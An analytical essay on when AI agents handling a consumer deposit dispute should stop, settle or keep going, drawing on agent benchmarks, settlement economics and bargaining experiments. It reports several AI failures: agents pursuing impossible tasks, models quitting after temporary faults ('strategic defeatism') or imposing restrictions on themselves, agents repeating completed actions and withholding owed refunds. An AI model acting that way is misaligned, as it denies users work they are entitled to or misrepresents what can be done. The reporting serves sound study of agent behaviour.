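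Dividing the work between two models greatly reduced how often they pursued impossible tasks. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of these tasks and GPT-OSS-120B with 24.3%. When Qwen planned the task and GPT-OSS carried it out, the rate fell to 2.6%. A planner has to list what a task requires before work starts, which probably makes a missing tool easier to notice. However, the rate covers only impossible tasks, so a pair that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The agent handling the deposit could easily do something similar before its first letter by listing what a successful claim needs, including proof of the phone call and a contract that accepts notice by phone, and checking whether it can get each item.

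Earlier models were much worse at recognising an unattainable objective. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller model from each family on planning problems whose solvability a program can check. An unsolvable problem might ask for a delivery in a city that has no truck. The models recognised that a problem was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up on a solvable one only once in 1,440 attempts. Those models needed to stop more often, and there was little risk that they would stop too often. Developers of later models can't count on that, because some agents quit too soon, as described below.

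### Estimating what is left to pay

A feasible objective may still cost more than it is worth. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more a task will cost. It used five models and four kinds of work: solving box-pushing puzzles, answering research questions, repairing software and running a simulated warehouse.

Lin and colleagues first let the agent finish or fail, recording the resources each step used. Then, for each step, they showed the same model everything that had happened up to that point, told it how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper estimate or declare the task impossible. Because the run was already over, they could compare each answer with what happened. Asking afterwards also kept the resources used by the questions out of the task's total.

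A range scores points only if it contains the true figure, and narrower ranges score more. Suppose the agent will need another $120 to recover the deposit. A range of $100 to $160 contains that figure, and its width of $60 is half of $120, so it scores 0.5. A range of $60 to $100 scores zero because it does not include $120. A range of $0 to $600 also scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

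On every kind of work, all five models gave ranges that were below the true cost more often than above it. Even the most accurate ranges, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse work, contained the true cost only half the time. How well a model did the work was a poor predictor of how well it estimated the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs (71.9%), but its ranges contained the true cost 30% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which completed 57.8% of the repairs.

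The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if a harness ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
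|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem too large given how late the alarm usually comes. A likely explanation is that the harness acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have returned to "feasible" one step later, and a long run gives the model many chances to output "impossible" at least once.

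Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on which costs count. Suppose the largest saving (64% of the spending on failed disputes) and the largest loss of success (4.2 percentage points) both applied to the deposit, with the plan of up to two letters. On a $600 claim, the lower success rate would cost about $25 per dispute. About three-quarters of such disputes fail after two letters. If only the $1 of computing per letter counts, stopping early would save about $1 per dispute, which is not worthwhile. At the full $60 per letter, it would save about $58 and be well worth it.

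In this experiment, "impossible" means only that this run will fail within its budget. A second attempt, or the same attempt with more money, might succeed. An agent that stops on this signal shouldn't tell the customer that nobody could recover the deposit.

Training improves a model's judgement of whether a task is feasible more than its estimate of the cost. After Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples from the box-pushing puzzles, its accuracy in judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training by trial and error, only 47% of its estimated ranges contained the true cost. Models trained on one kind of task also kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved to another. Practice at estimating the cost of puzzles would therefore probably do little to help an agent estimate the cost of pursuing a complaint.

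### Signs of failure the agent doesn't report

A harness can also look for signs of failure without asking the agent. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The classifiers checked the agent after each of its first six rounds in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. They could predict failure after the first round, when a classifier that used only the agent's behaviour did barely better than chance.

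Ruan and colleagues let the developer choose what share of the runs that would have succeeded must survive every check. With the share set at 90%, stopping early saved between 25% and 60% of all tokens, depending on the model and the task. Raising it to 95% reduced the largest saving to 45%.

Repeated checks can stop more runs that would have succeeded than a single check does. If two checks each let through 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. Similarly, an agent that reconsiders after every refusal whether the deposit is lost risks, each time, dropping a claim it would have won.

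Showing that a check is safe takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent drops no more than one winnable refund in a hundred. Even if the check would have dropped none of the successful disputes in the sample, the sample must include at least 299 of them. With fewer, an agent that drops slightly more than one in a hundred would have more than a 5% chance of dropping none of them by luck.

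The models in this experiment had at most about seven billion parameters, and reading activations requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses signs in the output instead. Its classifier uses how unsure the model was of its least likely tokens, how much it wrote and how far each step repeated the one before. On question answering and programming tasks, it reduced the energy that Qwen3-30B-A3B wasted on failed runs by 15 to 20% and lost less than 5% of the successes. Like the repetition checks built into some harnesses, it might still miss reworded versions of the same letter.

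Predicting failure is useful only if there is something better to do next. When Jain and Vedam restarted struggling coding agents, the new attempts mostly failed too. Dropping a failing dispute, by contrast, saves time for both the customer and the company.

### Working on after success

An agent can also keep working on an objective it has already achieved. *Termination Lag* measures this in recent models. On a set of Python repairs, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then worked for another ten steps. In its successful runs, a median of 54% of the steps came after the fix. For GPT-6 Luna, the median was 36%.

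Some of this work was sensible, because the agents couldn't see the tests that would score them. More than half of GPT-6 Luna's later steps were checks, and only someone who already knew the fix was right could have skipped all those steps. However, across the settings studied, between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix ended with a broken one.

If the company writes that it has refunded the $600, the agent should check the card statement once, a few days later, to confirm that the money has arrived. Another message to the company could reopen the question of the two late days and put the refund at risk.

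### Quitting too soon

Most of these experiments look for agents that persist too long. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. Its 47 tasks require an agent to combine many connected tools, some of which fail at random and work again later. Some models gave up after a temporary fault and politely explained why they couldn't finish. Li and colleagues call this strategic defeatism and found it most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

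GPT-5.1 made an average of 2.6 valid tool calls per task and completed 19% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash made 10.2 and completed 55%, while people made 10.1 and completed 94%. GPT-5.1 also made fewer unwanted changes than any other model, so a test that counted only those changes would have ranked it first. The benchmark is small and most of the models it tested date from 2025, but it shows that an agent can look careful because it does very little.

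An agent can also let unfinished business lapse without deciding to quit. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models. Each agent looked after a simulated person's affairs for 60 days, during which 24 problems arose, each with a deadline. In one, an insurer listed a premium as unpaid although the bank had a receipt. GPT-6 Astra resolved 61.6% of the problems, Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 36.1%, and Grok 4.6 came last with 23.6%. Astra ran in a different harness from the others, which may account for part of its lead.

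In about half of the failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline, so missing information explains only some failures. Zhang and colleagues sorted 1,936 failures by cause and attributed 21.3% to the agent not taking or adjusting an available action, and 18.9% to restrictions it had imposed on itself. The second cause was much more common in Fable (23.4%) than in Astra (2.4%).

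One of these cases was close to a dispute. On day 19, an agent running Qwen asked for a rent review and was told that its evidence didn't match the required procedure. Nobody had asked for another record, but the agent guessed that one was missing and saved a note to try again once it arrived. On day 24, the agent reported that it was still waiting.

A bad note of this kind is easy to correct once somebody notices it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a false note saying that it must not contact the other party, and it made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials. With the note corrected to say that it could ask questions but not commit to anything, it inquired in all 60. It never tried to get around the ban on contact in 360 control trials where the ban was real, so at least in this case, making the agent inquire more often did not make it less obedient.

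In 33 runs, the same agents also retried operations that had already gone through, and the system rejected these attempts 106 times. Most of these cases involved Gemini, which in one run reused the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. To avoid both needless waiting and repeated work, the agents needed an accurate record of what was still open, what they were waiting for and whether they still had to wait.

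### A refusal is not a missing tool

In almost all these tests, the designers decide in advance whether a task is possible. The tool is gone or the records never existed, so asking again can't help. *OptionWorld* comes closest to a dispute, because its simulated institutions reject some requests, partly settle others and return others for correction. Agents did well when a reply specified what to change. The five systems that shared a harness followed up all 99 returned requests for which there was still time, and 91 of those succeeded. But the designers had also set the conditions for success in advance, so the agent had to find an acceptable request, not persuade someone who wanted to keep the money.

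The company holding the deposit can change its mind, so whether the deposit can be recovered isn't settled in advance. In the earlier example, two refusals cut the chance that the company pays if pressed from 50% to 33%, and a third letter would succeed about 10% of the time. The outcome of that letter doesn't prove whether the agent was right to send it.

Paired tests fail for the same reason. Two companies might send the same refusal even though one would pay after the next letter and the other never would. If the files are otherwise identical, no agent can tell them apart or do better than the 25% that an agent acting at random can reach. Researchers would instead have to judge the agent's estimates over many disputes. About one in ten of the letters it gives a 10% chance of success should succeed.

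A company also has a motive to make its refusal look final, because it keeps $600 if the agent wrongly believes that further letters are useless. Nobody profits in this way when an agent wrongly believes that a tool is missing. If refund agents reliably stopped at the first sign of impossibility, companies would soon learn to put "this decision is final" in their first reply.

Some questions in a dispute have fixed answers, such as whether the issuer's 120 days have passed or whether the contract accepts notice by phone. The feasibility tests are a reasonable guide to how well agents answer those questions, but a poor guide to how well they predict whether a company will give in. An agent should tell the customer that the card issuer can no longer reverse the charge and that the company will probably refuse again. If it describes both obstacles as "impossible", the customer may not realise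 that they can still pay for another letter.

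## Settlement: when a deal beats going on

Suppose that after two refusals the company offers the customer $250 to end the matter. Before the offer, stopping was worth nothing, so the agent had reason to take any step worth more than its cost. Now it has reason to go on only if doing so is worth more than $250 after costs.

Settling ends a dispute by agreement, usually with one side dropping the rest of its claim in return for something. Giving up needs nobody's agreement and brings in nothing. A customer who settles can't revive the claim later, as they normally could until the legal deadline if they had only dropped it. An agent should give up a claim when no further step is worth its cost, but it should settle even a good claim if the offer is better than what the claim is worth in court after costs.

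### The settlement range

Suppose the next step is small-claims court, where each side would spend another $120 on fees and time, with no reimbursement for the winner. Money already spent on letters doesn't count. The agent estimates the customer has a 0.6 chance of winning the $600, and the company puts that chance at 0.5.

Going to court is therefore worth 0.6 × $600 − $120 = $240 to the customer. This is the customer's walk-away value, meaning what a party expects to get without a settlement, after its remaining costs. The company expects court to cost it 0.5 × $600 + $120 = $420. Any payment between $240 and $420, the settlement range, leaves both sides better off than a trial. The company's $250 is just inside this range.

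| Customer's estimate of winning | Company's estimate of the same chance | Least the customer should accept | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $240 | $420 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | $360 | $300 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | $120 | $480 |

In the second row, no payment suits both sides, so there is no range. In the third row, each side thinks the other will probably win, and the range is twice as wide as in the first.

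No deal is possible if (*P* − *Q*) × *J* > *C*, where *P* is the customer's estimate, *Q* is the company's, *J* is the sum at stake and *C* is the two sides' combined remaining costs. William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner developed this condition in the early 1970s. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), give a version that also allows for the cost of settling. In the deposit case the combined costs are $240, so a deal is impossible only if the estimates differ by more than 0.4. If drawing up a settlement cost each side $20, the settlement range would shrink to between $260 and $400, and a gap of more than a third would rule out a deal.

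Under this condition, AI agents can prevent settlements by making it cheaper to go to court. Suppose they cut each side's cost of going to court from $120 to $20. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the customer now needs at least $340 and the company will pay at most $320, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Failing to settle wastes less money than before ($40 instead of $240), but the court still has to hear the case. Agents that lower court costs will make settlement easier only if they also bring the two estimates closer together.

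The settlement range can also shrink as a case goes on, because settling can't save money already spent. If each side has spent $100 of its $120 in costs on preparing, settling saves the two sides only $40 together. Spending can also make a threat to sue more credible, because carrying it out will then cost less.

Rules about who pays the costs matter too. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the customer's minimum would rise slightly, to $264, and the company's maximum would stay at $420. But $840 instead of $600 would depend on the result. Two confident parties would each expect the other to pay, and a gap in beliefs of 0.29 would be enough to prevent a deal.

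These calculations treat a certain $240 as equal to a gamble worth $240 on average. Klerman and Lee note that Landes and Gould allowed for people who dislike risk, while later versions left this out. A customer with rent to pay might sensibly take $200 now, even though court is worth more on average. The inputs are also guesses. In *Don't Apply Risk Analysis To Discounted Settlement Value*, Brazil, a retired judge, warns lawyers on both sides against pricing cases this way, partly because the estimates are unreliable. In the deposit case, lowering the agent's estimate from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the customer's minimum by $60, so the agent should show the customer how much the answer depends on that estimate.

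### A range doesn't set a price

The range from $240 to $420 leaves $180 to divide. A payment of $250 gives the customer $10 of it and the company $170. Any deal in the range benefits both sides, but each can gain more by holding out, so they may still fail to agree.

In one procedure, each side gives a secret figure to a third party. If the company's figure is at least as high as the customer's, they settle at the midpoint, and otherwise they go to court. If both report their true limits, the customer writes $240, the company writes $420, and they settle at $330. But the customer can get a better deal by asking for more than $240, and the company by offering less than $420. If the customer writes $380 and the company $300, they go to court even though any payment between $240 and $420 could have ended the dispute. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 why this problem can't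 be assumed away when each side knows its own limit but not the other's. A settlement therefore requires a range of payments that both sides would accept, but such a range doesn't guarantee one.

The agent should treat the $250 as an opening offer. It is worth only $10 more than going to court, and a counteroffer of $380 risks little if the company is likely to leave its first offer open. If $250 really is the company's final offer, the agent should recommend accepting it.

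### Mutual optimism and the cases that reach court

George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) explains, without assuming bias, why two parties looking at the same dispute can have such different estimates. In their model, every dispute has a place on a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the court finds for the plaintiff in every case on one side of it. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their case with some random error.

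In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff thinks the case sits exactly on the standard and so estimates a 50% chance of winning. The defendant places the case one standard deviation lower and puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. If both sides placed the case two standard deviations lower than that, they would disagree just as much about the facts, but their estimates would be 2.2% and 0.1%. Small errors about the facts therefore change the estimates far more in close cases than in clear ones.

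Even a 34-point gap wouldn't rule out a deal on the $600 deposit, because 0.34 × $600 is $204, which is less than the joint costs of $240. The same gap would rule out a deal on a $1,000 deposit with the same costs. A two-point gap would do so only on a claim of more than $11,000.

So the cases that reach trial aren't a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee find strong support for this idea, but only modest support for Priest and Klein's better-known prediction that plaintiffs tend to win about half of tried cases when both sides have equal stakes. In one of the best tests they cite, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files, including those for settled claims. Most claims that involved a real medical error settled, and 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of claims that involved no error. The effect isn't universal, since a study of contingent-fee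 cases in New York City found that settlements were almost identical on average to the expected value of trial awards.

An agent should be wary of judging a deposit claim by how often customers win such cases in court. If companies settle the claims they expect to lose, published rulings will come mostly from weaker claims, and the customers' win rate in those rulings will make a good claim look worse than it is.

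Cases fail to settle more often than the small number of trials suggests, because courts dispose of many without a trial or a settlement. Priest and Klein inferred from a trial rate of 1% that 99% of cases settled, but Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Outside the United States, it is often 20% or lower.

### What only one side knows

Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model assumes instead that one party knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the company logs incoming calls, and at half of all such companies the customer's call is in the log. The customer would win in court with probability 0.8 if the call is in the log and 0.3 if it isn't. Only the company knows whether it is, and the customer can make only one final demand.

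A company with a damaging log would pay up to $600 to stay out of court, and one with a clean log up to $300. Every company therefore pays if the customer demands $300, but only those with damaging logs pay if the customer demands $600. The others go to court, where the claim is worth $60 after costs. The higher demand is still better for the customer because it brings in $330 on average. But it sends half of the disputes to court, even though neither party is overconfident or unreasonable and any payment between $60 and $300 would have suited both.

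After a refusal, the customer learns that the log is probably clean and would like to lower the demand. But a company that expects this will refuse the first demand whatever is in its log. The model predicts another bias in court records. In this example, customers who reach court win only 30% of the time, but they would win 55% of the time if every dispute went to court.

Sharing evidence helps with both problems. Prescott and Spier consider settlement extremely likely when both sides are well informed and largely agree about the probable outcome, provided a trial would cost them something. If the customer's phone records raised the company's estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 while the customer's stayed at 0.8, the dispute would gain a settlement range of $360 to $540, where before it had none. An agent that finds such records should usually send them with its next demand rather than save them for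 the hearing.

### The same file, read from two sides

Giving both sides the same information isn't always enough to get them to settle. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students bargained in pairs over a $100,000 claim arising from a motorcycle accident. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages about the case, and each earned a reward for correctly guessing a judge's award. They then had thirty minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

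| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who first listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the ordinary pairs, the plaintiff nearly always expected a larger award than the defendant did. This is a self-serving bias, because the students had the same facts and differed only in their assigned roles. In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students also read a short note explaining that disputants tend to overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and then had to list their own. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The sample was small and the parties were students, but the effect was large. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people weighing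 information selectively, and also found it in a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

In the earlier experiments that Babcock and colleagues describe, a warning about the bias had no effect on its own. People who learned about the bias expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves.

A personal agent could pick up the customer's bias without having one of its own, just as a user's tentative wrong answer misled GPT-5.6 Luna in Xiao and Yu's study. The exercise from the experiment takes an agent very little effort. Before it estimates the chance of winning, it can write down the best case for the company: the written notice came two days late, the call may not be in the log, and the contract may not accept notice by phone. A developer could also ask a second model for an estimate without saying which side it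 is working for. The developer would have to test whether either step makes the agent's estimates more accurate.

### Stakes that resist a price

Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide. A maintainer either accepts a piece of code or rejects it, and two people can't both hire the same hall on the same Saturday. There may in principle be a range of terms that both sides would prefer to continuing the dispute, but no available deal that falls inside it. The usual solution is to add something that can be divided, such as money, or something the two sides value differently.

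The second method can settle a dispute even when no cash amount would be acceptable to both sides. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.3, the customer needs at least $360 and the company will pay at most $300. The hall is empty on most Tuesdays, though, and if a free Tuesday booking is worth $400 to the customer and costs the company $150, both would prefer it to court. An agent told only to "recover $600" might reject this offer because it contains no money.

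Ideas of fairness can also prevent a settlement. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes bargainers whose ideas of a fair split don't overlap, and quotes George Loewenstein as saying that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. Some customers would rather lose the whole $600 than let the company keep a dollar of it. Lawyers rarely cite this as the reason a case went to trial. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud interviewed 735 attorneys for a study published in 1996, and only three mentioned a desire for vindication. Their clients might have answered differently, and a customer in a dispute over a party has no lawyer to talk them out of refusing a deal on principle. If an agent knows that a principle matters more to the customer than the money, it can ask for an apology or a change in the contract instead of more money.

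Companies base their principles more on calculation. Suppose the company expects that paying this customer will encourage others to ask, at a cost of $300. The most it would pay then falls from $420 to $120, leaving no amount that both sides would accept. A promise of confidentiality might restore the settlement range. The company's maximum can also rise if it fears a ruling that other customers could use. If losing in court would cost it another $400 in refunds, it would pay up to $620 to avoid a ruling, which is more than the deposit.

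### The case against settling

A confidential payment solves the company's problem by keeping other customers from finding out about the dispute. Owen Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984) is the classic argument against settling. He thought that a court's job is to explain and enforce the values in public law, and that parties who settle may get peace without justice. He also doubted that settlements reflect free bargaining. A poorer party may accept less because it is less able to predict the result, needs money at once or can't afford a trial. Someone who settles on behalf of a group may have no real authority from its members. And if a settlement later fails, a judge who never heard the case has little basis for deciding what to order.

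The settlement range reflects only what a deal is worth to the customer and the company, so it leaves out the first of these concerns. If the company is wrongly keeping deposits from 200 other people, a $330 payment to the customer who complained is a good deal for both parties, but it lets the practice continue.

One reply is that most disputes raise no question of public importance, and a few rulings can guide the many parties who settle afterwards. A small-claims judgment over one deposit is unlikely to bind any other court. Power and money also affect trials, so refusing to settle might not protect the poorer party. And it is hard to see why this customer should pay $120 and risk getting nothing to produce a ruling that mainly helps strangers.

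Both positions have merit, but Fiss's argument is much stronger for a civil rights case than for a cancelled party. A customer who settles over the party can still keep some of the public benefit by refusing a confidentiality clause or by reporting the company to a consumer regulator. An agent that handles thousands of such claims has a further reason to care about that benefit, because if it settles them all in secret, no court may ever rule on the contract.

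### How often litigants refuse an offer they should have taken

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared rejected settlement offers with the outcomes of 2,054 California civil cases decided by juries, judges or arbitrators. By the paper's definition, a party made an error if the outcome was no better for it than the last offer it had turned down.

| Who made the error | Share of cases | Average cost of the error |
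|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| Neither | 14.5% | none |

Plaintiffs erred far more often than defendants, but defendants' errors cost far more. Indisputably's *Bad Decisions to Go to Trial* describes an extreme example, in which Target refused to pay $12,000 on behalf of a child stuck by a hypodermic needle in its parking lot. Target had offered $750, and the verdict was $4.6 million. Plaintiffs' error rates varied widely by type of dispute. They erred in 44% of contract cases, for example, and in 81% of medical malpractice cases. Errors were somewhat less common when a trained mediator was acting as one side's lawyer, and neither side erred in 21% of those cases.

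These figures don't show that 61% of plaintiffs decided badly. A customer with a true 0.6 chance of winning in court is right to refuse $200, because going on is worth $240 on average. That customer will still lose 40% of the time, and every loss would count as an error. Kiser and colleagues also recorded an offer of "none" as $0, so a plaintiff who received no offer and then lost was counted as having erred. Plaintiffs in the error group won only $5,700 on average, which suggests that most of them lost.

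The averages look better than the error rates. Across all the cases, the figures imply that plaintiffs were awarded about $536,000 on average after turning down offers averaging $112,000, while defendants had refused demands averaging $667,000. Before legal fees, both sides as groups therefore did better in court than they would have by accepting the other's last proposal. A few very large verdicts account for much of the plaintiffs' average, so it is little comfort to a typical plaintiff. But it shows that frequent errors can coexist with a reasonable average result, as they do for a bettor who usually loses but wins enough on the remaining bets to make up for it.

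Legal fees could easily reverse the comparison. Fulcrum Inquiry (2009) notes that the study leaves them out because the data are rarely available, and that unrecovered fees add to the cost of an error dollar for dollar. Other omissions have the opposite effect. A company that refuses reasonable demands may lose some cases but gain a reputation that discourages others from suing, and Trueman reports that some lawyers who erred by this measure would take the same cases to trial again.

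California also lets a party make a formal offer that shifts some costs onto an opponent who refuses it and then does no better at trial. Defendants erred in 46% of cases when only the plaintiff had made such an offer, compared with 22% when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suspect that the penalty encourages gambling. That would fit the arithmetic of loser-pays rules, but the difference could also arise because plaintiffs make formal offers mainly when they have a strong case and a modest demand.

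The study's largest gap is that it covers only people who refused to settle. No study of verdicts can fill that gap, because nobody knows what a court would have awarded in the cases that settled. Evidence that litigants hold out too long therefore does not show how many of those who settled accepted too little.

### Language models at the bargaining table

Experiments on language models can test for both errors. Araujo and Uhlig's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People usually offer a little over 40%. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models sometimes played for themselves and sometimes advised a person.

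| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Some models gave away far too much. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to the other player, an AI, to make sure it accepted. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person in the same position. The models often explained their offers mainly as a way to avoid a refusal. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite is partly the cause.

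Other offers were too low to succeed. When GPT-5 mini advised one person on what to offer another, it suggested about 3%. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people refuse anything under 25%, so they calculated that a proposer who followed this advice would lose about 92% of what they could have had. The size of that loss depends on the assumption, but real people do tend to reject offers of 3%.

GPT-5 mini sensibly accepts almost any offer in this game, because a player who refuses gets nothing. In the deposit case, though, a customer who refuses still has a claim worth $240. An agent that treated the two situations alike would accept $20 if the company offered it. The experiment can't show whether agents do this, because it gave the models no fallback and no chance to haggle. Most of the models were also small, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

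Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested longer negotiations in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They took 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, play the parties and a mediator. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties discussed it for up to five rounds, and the mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final version.

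| How the parties were told to behave | Agreements | Satisfaction, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 82% | 55 |
| All compete | 11% | 35 |
| All avoid conflict | 37% | 45 |
| All accommodate the others | 97% | 53 |
| All collaborate | 99% | 61 |

Making one randomly chosen party competitive cut the agreement rate to 29%. A few words in a prompt can therefore change a model from nearly always settling to hardly ever settling. A customer who tells an agent to "fight for every cent" may not realise how much that instruction reduces the chance of a settlement.

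The accommodating parties agreed almost as often as the collaborating ones but were less satisfied, which Chen and colleagues interpret as superficial agreement. The satisfaction scores are the weaker part of the evidence, because a model assigned them and they only loosely matched legal experts' judgements. More importantly, the simulation never compared the deals with what a court would have awarded, so we can't tell whether an agreement rate of 97% came from good deals or bad ones.

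Studies of agents that buy and sell have found costly mistakes of the second kind. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate consumer purchases for both buyers and sellers. It reports that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, and that results varied widely depending on which agent a person used. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, found that agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A company dealing with such an agent would therefore benefit from sending a low offer quickly.

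Language models thus sometimes settle too early and sometimes too late, and which error they make depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the party it thinks it is acting for. One safeguard is for the agent to calculate the $240, and record the estimates behind it, before reading the company's first offer. It can then change the figure only if the evidence or the remaining costs change, and the harness can flag any deal below that figure before the agent accepts it.

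The agent also has to compare the $240 with what the customer will actually receive. Companies don't always pay what they promise, and agents running simulated vending businesses have withheld refunds they owed. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company never pays the $250, the offer is worth only $200, and the agent should ask for payment before the customer signs away the claim.

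## Contests in which both sides keep paying

In the letter-writing examples, the company either paid when pressed or never paid, whatever it expected the agent to do. A real company takes those expectations into account, because holding out uses staff time and is worthwhile only if the customer might soon give up. Each side's best choice then depends on when the other will quit.

### A dollar for sale

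The economist Martin Shubik described a simple contest of this kind in *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their last bid and gets nothing. Suppose bids rise by five cents at a time. Erin opens with 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Felix bids 10 cents, because a profit of 90 cents is better than none. Erin now stands to lose 5 cents, so she bids 15.

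Once Felix has bid 50 cents and Erin 55, the auctioneer is certain to make money, because the two bids add up to $1.05. The bidding continues until Erin has bid 95 cents and Felix a dollar. Felix can now break even at best. If Erin stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Felix stops, she loses only 5 cents. So she bids, and Felix has to choose between losing a dollar and bidding $1.10.

The choice is the same when the bids reach $2 or $3. Each new bid is 10 cents higher than the bidder's last one and wins a dollar if the other person stops, so it is worth making whenever the chance that they will stop is better than one in ten. Shubik wrote that the two bidders often ended up paying a total of three to five dollars.

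In theory, bidders who know each other's budgets can avoid this. Barry O'Neill worked out the solution in 1986 by reasoning backwards. Suppose each bidder has $2.50. Someone who has already bid $1.55 would gain by jumping to $2.50, because that costs 95 cents more and is certain to win the dollar. Nobody should therefore try to outbid a person who has reached $1.55. By the same reasoning, someone who has bid 60 cents would gain by jumping to $1.55, so nobody should try to outbid them either. Erin should open with 60 cents, and Felix should let her have the dollar. But this works only if both know the budgets exactly and trust each other to follow the whole argument. Those conditions are hard to meet for people at a party or for two companies' software.

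### Waiting each other out

The war of attrition is a similar contest in which both sides pay for as long as it lasts. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed it in the 1970s to explain how animals compete by displaying at each other until one leaves. Suppose the customer paid the deposit through a service that now holds the $600 until one side drops its claim. The dispute costs each side $60 a week, and neither gets that money back.

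A fixed quitting date doesn't work for both sides. If the company knew that the agent would quit after eight weeks, it would hold out, because spending $480 would win it $600. If it knew that the agent would last twelve weeks, it would quit at once, because outlasting the agent would cost $720. The agent would then have no need to plan for twelve weeks.

Quitting at a random time is the only plan that both sides can follow without either wanting to change it. Staying another week costs a side $60 and wins it $600 if the other side quits that week, so staying breaks even when the other side has a 10% chance of quitting. At that rate, each side would stay for ten weeks on average, but the contest ends when the first one quits, which takes five weeks on average. By then each side has spent $300, so together they have spent the full $600 at stake. On average, the winner comes out $300 ahead and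 the loser $300 behind, so the expected gain from entering is zero for both sides. In about one contest in seven, each side spends more than $600.

Cheaper agents don't reduce this waste. If both sides use software that costs $1 a week, then on average each is prepared to hold out for 600 weeks, the contest lasts 300, and together they still spend $600. Any burden on other people, such as the payment service's staff, is sixty times as large as before.

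If only one side has a cheap agent, that side has a large advantage. A customer whose agent costs $1 a week could afford to wait 600 weeks for the $600, while a company paying $60 a week could afford only ten. A company that knows this should give in early, whether or not the customer's claim has merit.

The two sides may also have different stakes and not know each other's. The side with less at stake then tends to quit first, so holding out is a sign of a high stake. If each side's stake is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $600, together they spend $200 on average, and the money goes to the side that values it more. The waste is smaller, but an agent should now treat each week of resistance as a sign that the company will hold out even longer.

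### When every step makes sense and the whole doesn't

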